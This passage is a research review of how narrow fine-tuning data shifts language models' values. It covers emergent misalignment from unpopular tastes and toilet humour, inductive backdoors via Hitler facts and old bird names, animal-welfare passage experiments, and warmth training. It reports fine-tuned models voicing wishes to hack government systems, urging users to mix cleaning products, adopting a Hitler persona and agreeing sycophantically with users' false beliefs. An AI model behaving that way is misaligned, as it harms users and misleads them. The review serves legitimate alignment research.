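Chatbots usually avoid having favourites, so expressing any opinion at all could have caused the misalignment. Woodruff therefore made a control dataset of popular tastes, stated in the same contexts and just as strongly. It caused notably less misalignment. Other datasets had longer answers, in which the assistant explained its taste, and varied how strongly the assistant felt. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length.

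The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-32B, a model from another company. This result and the control make hidden traces an unlikely cause, since Claude wrote the training data and nobody had trained or told Claude to be misaligned.

These controls isolate unpopularity well, but it is the assistant's stated tastes that are unpopular. "My favourite music is accordion polka" is a stated claim, and the control dataset changes that claim while keeping the style similar. The experiment therefore shows that claims about one subject can give a model values on another, as Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found with country music and hip-hop. It does not show whether style can do the same.

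One commenter asked whether the model had become evil or merely unpopular in its opinions. Accordion polka remixes and flat-Earth theory are both unpopular. Some of the standard questions don't distinguish an evil model from a contrarian one. For example, when a user asks which historical figures to invite to dinner, a contrarian model might name a dictator just to be different.

The commenter suggested asking about unpopular but well-meant opinions, such as the view that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A contrarian model should still call it poor advice, whereas a malicious one should tell people to follow their passions. Another commenter pointed out that contrarianism doesn't easily explain dangerous practical advice, which some longer question sets also test for.

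A third comment describes an experiment that would isolate style by training one model on smirking answers and another on sheepish ones, with the same stated tastes in both. Someone who names an unfashionable band with a smirk wants a reaction and might well choose Hitler as a dinner guest too, while someone who names it with embarrassment probably just likes the band. Woodruff's mild answers partly test this. They still caused misalignment, which suggests that the taste matters more than how forcefully the assistant states it.

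### Toilet humour

Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless answers with a toilet theme. In one, a user asks how a farmer could improve crop yields and the assistant suggests manure. The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers to the standard questions. For example, it said it wanted to hack into government systems and encouraged a user to mix cleaning products. A control copy trained on normal answers to the same training questions gave harmful answers less often. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce misaligned answers 1–2% of the time.

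Bostock noticed a weakness in the control. The original model's prediction error was about 6 on the toilet answers and about 3 on the normal ones. Both errors fell to about 1 during training, so training had changed the toilet model more.

A commenter then reworked the toilet answers in mystical language, in which a farmer spreading manure is "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The model predicted these even less accurately, with a starting error of about 7, yet they caused less misalignment. The comparison was informal and used a small model, but it is useful because the subject stayed the same while the text became stranger, so strangeness alone can't explain the harmful answers. People also expect different behaviour from a mystic than from someone who brings excrement into every conversation.

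*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, explains emergent misalignment without assuming that the model infers what kind of person wrote its training text. A model stores many concepts as overlapping patterns, so training that strengthens one concept also strengthens harmful concepts close to it. Toilet talk might be close to harmful content, and mysticism further away. This account is hard to separate from author inference, since two concepts may be close together partly because the same people write about both.

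### Bird names from 1838

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. When users asked about other things, the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, an effect the researchers call weird generalisation. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026).

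The training answers are 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since dropped out of use. One is "Black-capped Titmouse", for the bird Americans now call the black-capped chickadee. Using the old name is a matter of word choice, and the answer contains no claim about what year it is. In that respect, the bird names are a purer change of style than the unpopular tastes.

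The effect seems to depend heavily on the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found a broad 19th-century persona in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open model and no significant effect in the small model Qwen3-8B. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on 600 examples with old bird names, at most 10% of the models' answers to ten general questions seemed to come from the 19th century.

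With 5,000 examples, the rate was at most 4.9%, whether the names were all old or all current ones from the same book. The persona became common in these small models only when the training data mixed old names with many current ones, and then only in conversations that resembled the old-name examples.

Even these rates are probably too high. When Clarke and colleagues checked 220 answers that their judge had labelled as 19th-century, a human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained scraps of archaic or historical language but no consistent character. The judge had sometimes mistaken a style for a persona, much as the profanity judge had mistaken a style for bad values. A stricter rater looked at 40 of the answers and found a coherent persona in 27.5%, compared with the first rater's 47.5% for the same answers.

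The ten questions also mix facts, such as the number of US states, with values, such as how men and women should divide work. The overall rate counts both a state total that leaves out Alaska and an answer that women should stay at home as signs of the persona, so it doesn't show how much of the change concerns values.

### Ninety facts about one man

Betley, Cocola and colleagues also wrote 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each is harmless and could be true of many people. A model fine-tuned on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Because the facts are claims, this experiment is further from a change of style than the one with bird names, but none of the facts states a political or moral view.

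Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, repeated the training on GPT-4.1. The model identified as Hitler in 71% of its answers to questions about itself after two passes through the data, and in 99% after five. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the original models, without a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), identified as Hitler in only 31% of cases and gave misaligned answers in 11%, so a model can identify as Hitler more often than it expresses his values.

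Berczi and colleagues also put the facts in the prompts of models that had not been trained on them. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler quite suddenly, at around six facts, which fits the idea that each fact multiplies the odds of one author. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions. With enough facts in the prompt, GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

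A commenter who tried something similar found that Llama often recognized the exercise and replied that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues agreed that models given facts in a prompt are largely role-playing. They think fine-tuned models adopt the persona more fully, but describe their evidence as early.

They also tried to reverse the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's persona by filling the prompt with reminders that it was an AI without a body or a childhood. The reminders recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of training, but 14% after five. That is roughly what one would expect if training and prompts both supply evidence about who is speaking, so that more training takes more contrary evidence to outweigh.

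However, there is good evidence that the fine-tuned model isn't a consistent imitation of Hitler. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had a judge group the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. They chose clear questions, mostly with high stakes or obvious right answers, so that there was little reason for a model's answers to conflict. Current commercial models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Fine-tuned models, including one trained on the Hitler facts and one trained on toilet-themed answers, contradicted themselves more.

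Some of this is compatible with persona selection, since the model may answer as Hitler in one conversation and as the usual Assistant in the next. But it is much harder for persona selection to explain why the model trained on the Hitler facts was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A person who believed he was Hitler wouldn't think the user was Hitler too. Graham and colleagues conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context, which sounds more like a stronger tendency to raise a topic than the adoption of an author's persona.

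The model could still do sums as well as before, so general damage to its abilities doesn't explain the confusion. A researcher who suspects a model has taken on a persona should ask it about other people as well as about itself.

### Why a persona might be easier to learn than a habit

GPT-4.1 could have learned to give old names for birds without changing anything else. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that its pretraining data includes plenty of writing by people from the 19th century, but probably none by anyone who wrote about birds as people did in 1838 and about everything else as people do today. A reader commenting at Schneier on Security summarises the argument this way and adds that fine-tuning may penalise complicated rules, such as one that applies only to birds.

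Berczi and colleagues describe a related idea as a Bayesian Occam's razor, which favors one broad explanation of varied evidence over a collection of narrow ones. This works well for the biography, because explaining the 90 facts without Hitler takes something like 90 separate habits. A single habit can explain the bird names, so the razor favors the persona much less in that case.

It may even favour the habit. The lists from Audubon's book contain 208 names that have fallen out of use and 171 that people still use. A 19th-century speaker who picked names from them at random would give an outdated one about 55% of the time, whereas the training answers are outdated every time. Each answer therefore favours the habit over the persona by a factor of 379/208, or about 1.8:

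factor in favour of the habit after n answers = (379/208)ⁿ

After 23 answers, the factor is about a million. If 19th-century speakers were a million times as common in the pretraining data as modern people with this habit, a reader who weighed the evidence properly would be undecided after 23 answers and nearly certain of the habit long before the 208th. Real speakers don't pick birds at random, so the exact number means little, but a set containing only outdated names seems more likely to come from a modern person with a list than from a Victorian.

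If that is right, GPT-4.1 probably became Victorian because of the way training changes a model, not because a Victorian was the best fit for the text. The training data covers only birds, so a model that turns Victorian on every subject makes no more errors in training than one that is Victorian only about birds. Strengthening the model's existing pattern for 19th-century writing may be a fairly small change to its weights. Confining that change to birds would take further adjustment, which training on this data doesn't reward.

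*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a persona is hard to confine to the subject it was trained on. How strongly a model shows the persona on that subject often predicts how strongly it does so on others, and methods that reduce this spread generally also reduce how well the model learns the persona.

The small models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, however, mostly kept giving modern answers after training on old bird names alone, so the persona can't be the easier thing to learn in every model. Larger models may represent 19th-century speakers in more detail, which would fit author inference. Testing this would require running the same training on several sizes of one model.

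Berczi and colleagues also found that putting up to 90 bird names in a prompt produced essentially no persona. They suggest that bird names, unlike Hitler's biography, don't correspond to a coherent character in the pretraining data. But fine-tuning on such names did give GPT-4.1 a 19th-century character, so the pretraining data must have contained one. Either the prompt didn't supply enough evidence, or fine-tuning does something besides getting the model to infer who is speaking.

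How far a behaviour spreads also depends on training conditions, whatever the text implies about its author. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the model's internal state and its state as the default Assistant. The greater this distance, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

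Zhao and colleagues then brought a playful persona closer to the default by training it to give the Assistant's usual responses to ordinary web text. When they next trained the model to flatter users under the playful prompt, flattery was only 5.6 points more common under that prompt than under others. Without the extra step, the difference was 26 points.

A model's habit of mentioning goblins can spread to many contexts even though it doesn't suggest any particular kind of author. Spread alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred an author from outdated bird names or swearing. Better evidence is that the model shows traits absent from the training text, such as treating the telegraph as new or demanding an ex-girlfriend's address. The evidence would be stronger still if those traits fit one kind of person and the model distinguished that person from the user.

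## Animal-welfare passages that differ in one linguistic feature

Rewriting a text in foul language or in Trump's voice changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model. Researchers at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small organisation that works on AI and animal welfare, tried to change one feature at a time. In June 2026 they reported that text asserting a position strengthens a model's preference for animal welfare, while hedging and concrete sensory description weaken it. They advise advocates whose writing may become training data to assert a position rather than describe a scene.

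### One scene written two ways

The researchers built 1,000 pairs of passages, 100 for each of ten features. The pairs cover 100 topics, including fishing, slaughter audits and laboratory animals. Each passage is about 140 characters long, and the two in a pair should differ only in whether they have the feature. For example, in a pair about an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft, the first-person version begins "I opened the vent panel", and the other begins "The crew member opened the vent panel".

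The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (one billion parameters) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (seven billion). For each feature, they trained one copy of each model on the 100 passages that have it and another on the 100 that lack it. Each set of 100 passages is only about 14,000 characters, or a few printed pages. They did each run with five random seeds, which vary chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, for a total of 100 trained copies of each base model.

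### The preference score

For each of 50 questions, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to two prepared answers, instead of having the model write its own. The questions are in the style of ANIMA, a public test of moral reasoning about animals. One is whether consumers should switch to cage-free eggs. The pro-welfare answer is that the hens' suffering makes cage-free the right choice, and the other is that the hens do suffer but the cost matters more.

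For each question:

preference score = log P(pro-welfare answer) / its length − log P(alternative) / its length

Length is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives a 30-token pro-welfare answer a total log-probability of −66 and a 20-token alternative −54. Per token, these are −2.2 and −2.7, so the score is the difference, +0.5. On average, the model assigns each token of the pro-welfare answer about 1.65 times the probability of each token of the alternative. Without dividing by length, the alternative would have had the higher log-probability because it is shorter.

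Both answers use nearly the same vocabulary because an earlier version of the experiment was flawed. In that version, the researchers measured how well each trained model predicted animal-welfare text, and moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. But the passages with moral vocabulary contained words like "cruelty" where their partners had "protocol", so the models were learning the words rather than a view. When the researchers made new pairs for these two features, with almost the same animal-welfare words in both passages, the effects nearly vanished.

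The two answers to each of the 50 questions share about seven animal-welfare words on average. A model that has only become more familiar with "suffering" and "welfare" should therefore gain about equally on both answers.

This fixes the test but not the training passages, which still differ in vocabulary. The researchers already had matched passages for moral vocabulary and hedging, so they could easily train a model on those and compute the preference score.

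They had also tried MAGIC, which estimates how a model's predictions would change if a given document were missing from its training data. The estimated effects shrank towards zero as the dataset grew from 100 to 1,000 pairs, and the largest ones changed sign between versions. The preference score is the third measure they tried. They had good reasons to drop the other two, but a result that appears on only one of three measures deserves some extra caution.

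### What changed after training

The untrained Llama model scored 0.774. The table shows post-training scores for the features with the clearest published figures. Rounding accounts for a mismatch of 0.001.

| Feature | Llama, trained with it | Llama, trained without it | Difference | Significant on Mistral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.688 | 0.496 | +0.192 | No |
| Moral vocabulary | 0.891 | 0.717 | +0.174 | Yes |
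| Emotion words | 0.656 | 0.485 | +0.171 | No |
| Concreteness | 0.679 | 0.742 | −0.064 | Yes |
| Hedging | 0.663 | 0.805 | −0.142 | Yes |
| First person | – | – | No significant effect | No |

The other four features were evaluative claims, narrative structure, severe harm and events set in the present. All four significantly raised Llama's score, and all but evaluative claims significantly raised Mistral's. The effects on Mistral were generally weaker; hedging, for example, made a difference of −0.096. The researchers suspect that 100 short passages are barely enough to shift a model of that size.

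A feature can show a positive difference even when training on passages with that feature made Llama less favourable to animals. Certainty had a large effect, for example, because confident passages lowered Llama's score by 0.086 while tentative ones lowered it by 0.278. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised Llama's score above its starting point. Mistral started lower, at 0.594, and its score mostly stayed there or rose slightly. Only moral vocabulary raised it much, to 0.753.

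The researchers think that training on a few narrow passages weakens a preference the model learned from a vast range of text. That is plausible, but they didn't train any copies on passages about another subject, so the loss could come from almost any fine-tuning on short texts. Even the lowest-scoring model in the table still preferred the pro-welfare answers on average, with a score well above zero. Before training, both models preferred those answers on 48 of the 50 questions, so the benchmark has little room to show more answers switching to the pro-welfare side.

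With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance of at least one false positive if no feature has any effect. That can't explain nine significant results on Llama. The smallest effects could still be false positives, although concreteness had a significant effect in the same direction on both models.

The choice of passages is a bigger worry. Certainty and hedging are nearly opposite ends of the same feature. In the confident passage, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" a trapped animal, and in the unhedged passage, the readings "confirm" one. Yet Llama scored 0.688 after training on the confident set and 0.805 after training on the unhedged set. The scores for the two tentative sets differ even more, at 0.496 and 0.663. So two sets on the same topics, written in much the same style, can produce scores that differ by about as much as the effects in the table.

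The five seeds don't measure this variation, because they all use the same passages. Testing a second model doesn't help much, since Mistral trained on the same passages and answered the same questions. But confident text had a larger effect than tentative text in both sets, which is some evidence that the direction of the difference is right. Writing several new sets of passages for each feature would show how reliable the effect sizes are.

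### The prepared answers also differ in style

The pro-welfare answers tend to be blunt and emphatic, while the alternatives tend to concede a point before a "but". On octopus farming, for example, the pro-welfare answer calls octopuses "highly sentient" and the harm "severe". The alternative leaves out "highly" and "severe" and concludes that demand makes farming them "ethically defensible enough".

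So the preference score may partly measure how much the model favors blunt sentences. A model trained on confident passages might assign a higher probability to any confident answer, whatever it says about animals. This would explain why certainty raised the score and hedging lowered it, and perhaps also why passages about severe harm raised it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes the general problem that two answers with the same meaning can get different log-probabilities because one uses less familiar words.

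The CaML researchers acknowledge that the answers differ in sentence structure, but think the effects are large enough to suggest that the model's stance causes them. The size of the effects can't show whether stance or sentence structure is the cause, because nobody has measured how large a purely stylistic effect would be.

One way to find out is to swap the styles in half of the questions. The pro-welfare answer could be "Cage-free eggs cost more, but the hens' suffering matters more", and the alternative could flatly assert that cages are fine. Another is to train models on confident and tentative passages about boiler maintenance. If this moved the score as much as the animal passages did, the animal passages probably taught the models little about animals.

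### Does asserting a position pass it on?

The researchers think the seven features raised the score because they all make the writer's position visible. In their view, a model trained on text that asserts a position learns that position, while a model trained on a description learns about the scene.

Changing a passage's moral vocabulary can also change its claims. One passage calls rescuing trapped animals a "moral duty" and neglecting them "cruelty", while its partner calls rescue a "protocol" and warns about blocked vents and contamination. The passages give different reasons for rescuing the animals, and only the first passage's reason concerns the animals' interests. A model that becomes more favourable to animals after reading the first passage has learned from a stated claim.

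Certainty had the largest effect, but the passage about what the sensors confirmed is confident about where the animal is and gives no view on how people should treat it. Setting a rescue "right now" instead of "years ago" doesn't express a position either. The evaluative passage calls the crew member's competence "admirable", which at most implies that the rescue was worth doing.

The passages about severe harm are even harder to reconcile with the advice. The example is pure description of an animal bleeding from deep cuts and struggling to breathe, and it left Llama at 0.829, above where it started. A description of cold steel and claws scraping on aluminium left the model at 0.679. The passages differ mainly in what they describe. With a limit of 140 characters, every word about the steel also leaves less room for the animal.

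Moral language had a significant effect on both models and raised both above their starting points, which is reasonably good evidence for using it. The results are poor evidence against description in general, because an advocate could just as well conclude that describing injuries helps and describing ventilation shafts doesn't.

### Which features are really style?

Going by the trapped-animal examples, only two of the ten features leave the claims almost unchanged.

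| | Features | What changes in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly pure style | First person, narrative structure | The pronoun, or whether the events form a story |
| Mixed | Certainty, hedging, emotion words, concreteness, events in the present | Word choice and tone, along with some facts |
| Nearly pure content | Moral vocabulary, evaluative claims, severe harm | The judgement made, or what happened to the animal |

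Emotion words show why the middle group is hard to interpret. Writing "cries" instead of "vocalizations" is mostly word choice. But the emotional passage also describes the animal as "trembling" and "frightened", while its partner calls it "motionless". An animal can't be both trembling and motionless, so the passages contradict each other about the facts. Likewise, hedging changes how sure the reader should be that there is an animal at all.

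First person, one of the two nearly pure style features, had no significant effect on either model. We can infer little from this about first-person text in which a speaker reacts to events, because replacing "the crew member" with "I" doesn't give the speaker any opinions.

Narrative structure raised the score on both models and is the experiment's best evidence for an effect of style. In the story version, the crew member opens the panel, peers inside and starts to free the animal. In the other version, the panel "is open" and extraction is "currently underway". This second version reads like an incident log, and a model might infer that people who write incident logs about animals are less concerned about them. However, the crew member in the story works "carefully", a word missing from the log, and the story mentions a helpful person throughout. These details could also have raised the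 score.

After this sorting, most of the evidence that style matters comes from one feature in two fairly small models. The researchers have published the passages, so others could repeat the training using only the pairs in which several people find no fact or judgement that appears in just one passage.

### Wikipedia edits and institutional reports

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), also from CaML, seems at first to contradict the advice to assert. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on 118 random Wikipedia passages and 118 edits by volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each passage helped the model with 80 questions about animal welfare.

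In each of five training orders, the ten most influential texts were all volunteers' edits. The edits that ranked highly most often gave concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Brief statements of a politician's position were mostly among the least influential.

But this method measures how well a model predicts text, not which side it takes. Many of the questions concern particular companies, so a supermarket's dated pledge helps with a question about its egg policy, while a politician's general support for animals doesn't. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what a chatbot would say in conversation. Their "concrete" detail also consists of names and dates, whereas the concrete passages in the paired experiment describe sights and sounds. Both results could be true, since detail might teach facts while moral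 language affects preferences.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents resembling institutional reports, in which concern for animals is a normal part of competent decisions. They deliberately avoided moral imperatives. The model scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% after training on questions and compassionate answers.

This is weak evidence for being indirect, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers. The documents also made many claims. They were generated from instructions stating that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems develop empathy for non-human entities, which puts them closer to documents that state values than to neutral descriptions. Because Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents with dialogues, their result can't show whether adding moral imperatives would have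 helped.

The documents' advantage didn't last. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The paired experiment tested its base models straight after training, so it is unknown whether effects from a few pages of text would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

### Personality scores after training on whole domains

*Experiences Build Characters* links style to personality using much more text. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on eleven mixtures of about 69 million tokens each, including court opinions, classic literature, and a mixture of scientific and mathematical writing. They then gave the models a multiple-choice questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and measured five features in a sample of each mixture.

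The paper gives a hypothesis for each feature. For instance, frequent commands should make a model more extraverted because it learns to write assertively. The paper measures lexical variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. For impersonality, it compares how often a text uses words like "it" and "they" with how often it uses "I", "we" and "you". It claims a causal link between such features and the models' personalities.

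The published scores for the eleven models don't support the hypotheses:

| Feature of the training text | Expected effect | Correlation across the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commands | More extraversion | −0.3 |
| Lexical variety | More openness | −0.1 |
| Sentence length | More conscientiousness | +0.3 |
| Swings between positive and negative sentiment | More neuroticism | −0.3 |
| Impersonality | Less agreeableness | −0.1 |

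Three of the five correlations have the opposite sign from the one expected. With only eleven models, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so even the two with the expected sign could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues instead explain the models one at a time. The mathematical model had by far the most commands in its training text, yet it was less extraverted than the original Llama. They suggest that mathematicians' habit of writing "we" made it agreeable. The training text of the model trained on technical forums and code also had many personal pronouns, but that model was among the least agreeable, which they attribute to frustrated forum posts. With five features to choose from, a researcher could easily find an explanation like this for almost any model.

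The command measure also has a problem, because it counts any sentence whose main verb is in its base form and has no subject. This includes "Let x be a prime number", which hardly anyone would call assertive.

Even strong correlations would not have shown that style was the cause. Legal and mathematical texts differ in subject, facts, vocabulary and typical authors as well as in their share of commands. Several mixtures also overlap (court opinions appear in two, for example), so the eleven models aren't fully independent. A causal test would take one body of text, turn statements such as "the syntax error needs fixing" into "fix the syntax error", and train a model on each version. The CaML pairs follow this approach, which makes them better evidence about cause despite their tiny size.

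It is also doubtful that the questionnaire measured personality. Someone who picked answers at random on a five-point scale would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The original Llama averaged between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. The trained models' averages were also close to 3.

A model that answers such questionnaires consistently may still behave differently from how it describes itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers about themselves with people's ratings of the models' open-ended responses. The average correlation was 0.09, even though the questionnaire was designed for language models.

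## Answers rewritten to sound warm

Many companies train chatbots to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that models fine-tuned on warmer answers made more factual errors and were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often agreed with a user's false belief. Of these two changes, only the sycophancy shows a value, because it involves giving the right answer to one user and the wrong one to another who would like to hear it.

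### The rewriting and the errors

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the voice of the user's closest friend while keeping its meaning and facts. They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals, then fine-tuned five models on the full set: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

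The original and warm models then answered questions in their own words, and an LLM judge marked each answer against a reference. Tone has less room to affect this score than it would in a judgement of values. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates were between 4% and 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points.

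*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes sample answers. When asked whether Denver's airport is a secret headquarters, the warm Llama-8B called the idea fascinating and encouraged the user to keep exploring. Other errors wouldn't please anyone, such as when the warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war without US involvement, then added that the US had played a significant role in it.

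### Sad users and false beliefs

In further tests, users added a false belief, a personal statement, or both to the question. When users stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. When users said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points.

The preprint gives each model's accuracy in each condition. The table shows how many points lower the warm models' accuracy was, as a simple average over the five models, so its figures differ slightly from the published estimates.

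| What the user adds | No stated belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| "This is just out of curiosity" or similar | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| Happiness | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Anger | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| Sadness | 11.3 | 14.7 |

Most of the gap exists before the user states any belief, and a false belief alone widens it by only about two points. Expressing closeness, happiness or anger makes little difference unless the user also states a false belief. In that case it widens the gap, but a casual remark of similar length does not. The model seems to defer to the user more readily when a conversation becomes personal.

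The effect of sadness varied widely between models. Qwen-32B's accuracy with sad users who stated a false belief fell from 77% to 49% after warmth training. For GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, sadness without a false belief made the accuracy gap between the original and warmth-trained versions smaller than on plain questions.

### The same answers made cold

To check whether fine-tuning alone had caused the warm models' extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

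GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies, so hidden traces of GPT-4o are an unlikely cause. Lost facts are also an unlikely cause. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts lost in the warm rewriting would probably be missing from the cold replies too, yet the cold models did fine. But the control can't rule out softened corrections, because GPT-4o may have made them firm again when it removed the reassurance.

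The researchers also trained the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm version, so that comparison is weaker than the other two. Cold replies aren't a neutral baseline either, because training on them raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 85%. A terse style apparently improves scores by itself.

### ChatGPT's original replies as a control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing baseline. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on either warm rewrites or ChatGPT's original replies. Averaged over the three models, the changes in accuracy were almost the same:

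| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7 points | −6 points |
| Trivia | −7 points | −7 points |
| Medical questions | −5 points | −5 points |

On these tests, the damage seems to come from training on the conversations, whatever their tone. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between long chats and short factual questions.

That is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which trained on similar conversations without such losses. The cold models were larger, which may have prevented the losses. The original replies also come from an older ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o had reworded both the warm and the cold ones, so a model trained on the originals may be learning to answer like a weaker chatbot. Training on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a neutral tone would show how much of the loss comes from warmth.

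The new control also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, the three models agreed with the user about 95% of the time on the sycophancy test, so warmth had little room to raise the rate.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is less reassuring about warmth. They built a smaller dataset that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o answer either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to each subject, such as firmly when a user was fishing for agreement. Training on the uniformly warm answers barely changed the three models' scores on common misconceptions. But their scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on an honesty test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. Training on the answers with suited tones changed the honesty scores by −8, +20 and −6 points.

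The honesty test has only 125 questions, and firm and warm answers may differ in content as well as tone. Still, the result roughly fits the idea that warmth affects how candidly a model answers users more than it affects the model's factual knowledge.

### Why warmth might lead to agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement go together in human writing because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others. If so, a model trained to sound like a close friend would infer from the tone what kind of person is writing, and would also learn to tell the white lies a friend would tell.

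If models already make this association, a prompt should bring it out without any training, and some evidence suggests that it does. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. In the preprint's results for Llama-70B, a warm prompt raised accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 83%, but lowered it from 72% to 68% when a sad user stated a false belief. However, the prompt also told the model to validate users' feelings, so some of the agreement may come from following that instruction.

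*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models as they played 275 characters from descriptions. In 9 of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more with users' opinions, with a correlation of up to 0.87. But most models agreed less when playing a character than when playing none. Llama-3.1-8B agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% on average in character. The researchers detected agreement by matching keywords, so they may have counted some polite phrases as agreement.

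A different explanation is that the rewriting changed the content. The prompt asked GPT-4o for "sincere reassurance and encouragement", and it is hard to reassure someone about a bad plan without implying that the plan is better than it is. If a few hundred of the 3,667 rewrites softened a correction, the models were trained on direct examples of putting comfort before accuracy. A check of 50 rewrites could easily miss such subtle changes.

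*FIGS* (2026) contains pairs of replies that could settle whether softened corrections are the reason models trained on warm replies become sycophantic. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reaches the justified conclusion and the other endorses the user's view. The pairs are used to check sycophancy scorers, at least one of which flags warmth itself as sycophancy, but they would also make good training data. If a model trained only on the warm replies with justified conclusions still became sycophantic, softened corrections couldn't be the reason.

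The model may also have learned to put its relationship with the user first. The warm models kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on a broad knowledge test. The table of users' statements also shows that closeness mattered only when there was a false belief to correct. But a model imitating a close friend would put the relationship first too, so these results don't distinguish a learned priority from an imitated character.

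Neither account explains the extra errors on medical questions from users who expressed no view. Part of the reason could be that the warm answers were shorter (734 characters compared with 877) and used some of that space for comfort. Errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length, but the adjustment treats reassurance and reasoning alike, so it can't show whether the warm answers contained less reasoning.

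There is fairly good evidence that warmth training makes models agree more with false beliefs, and weaker evidence that warmth causes the general loss of accuracy. Developers choose a warm tone on purpose because users like it, unlike Trump's voice or old bird names. So a company that is only trying to make its chatbot pleasant can also make it less honest in use. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI has already reversed one personality update to GPT-4o over concerns about sycophancy.

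### Blunt users and calm answers

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to train warmth without compliance. They argue that the assistant in ordinary chat data is usually warm while doing what the user wants, and rarely while holding a limit. They had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be sceptical and blunt, and the replies to be warm and calming.

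They then gave four models 300 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

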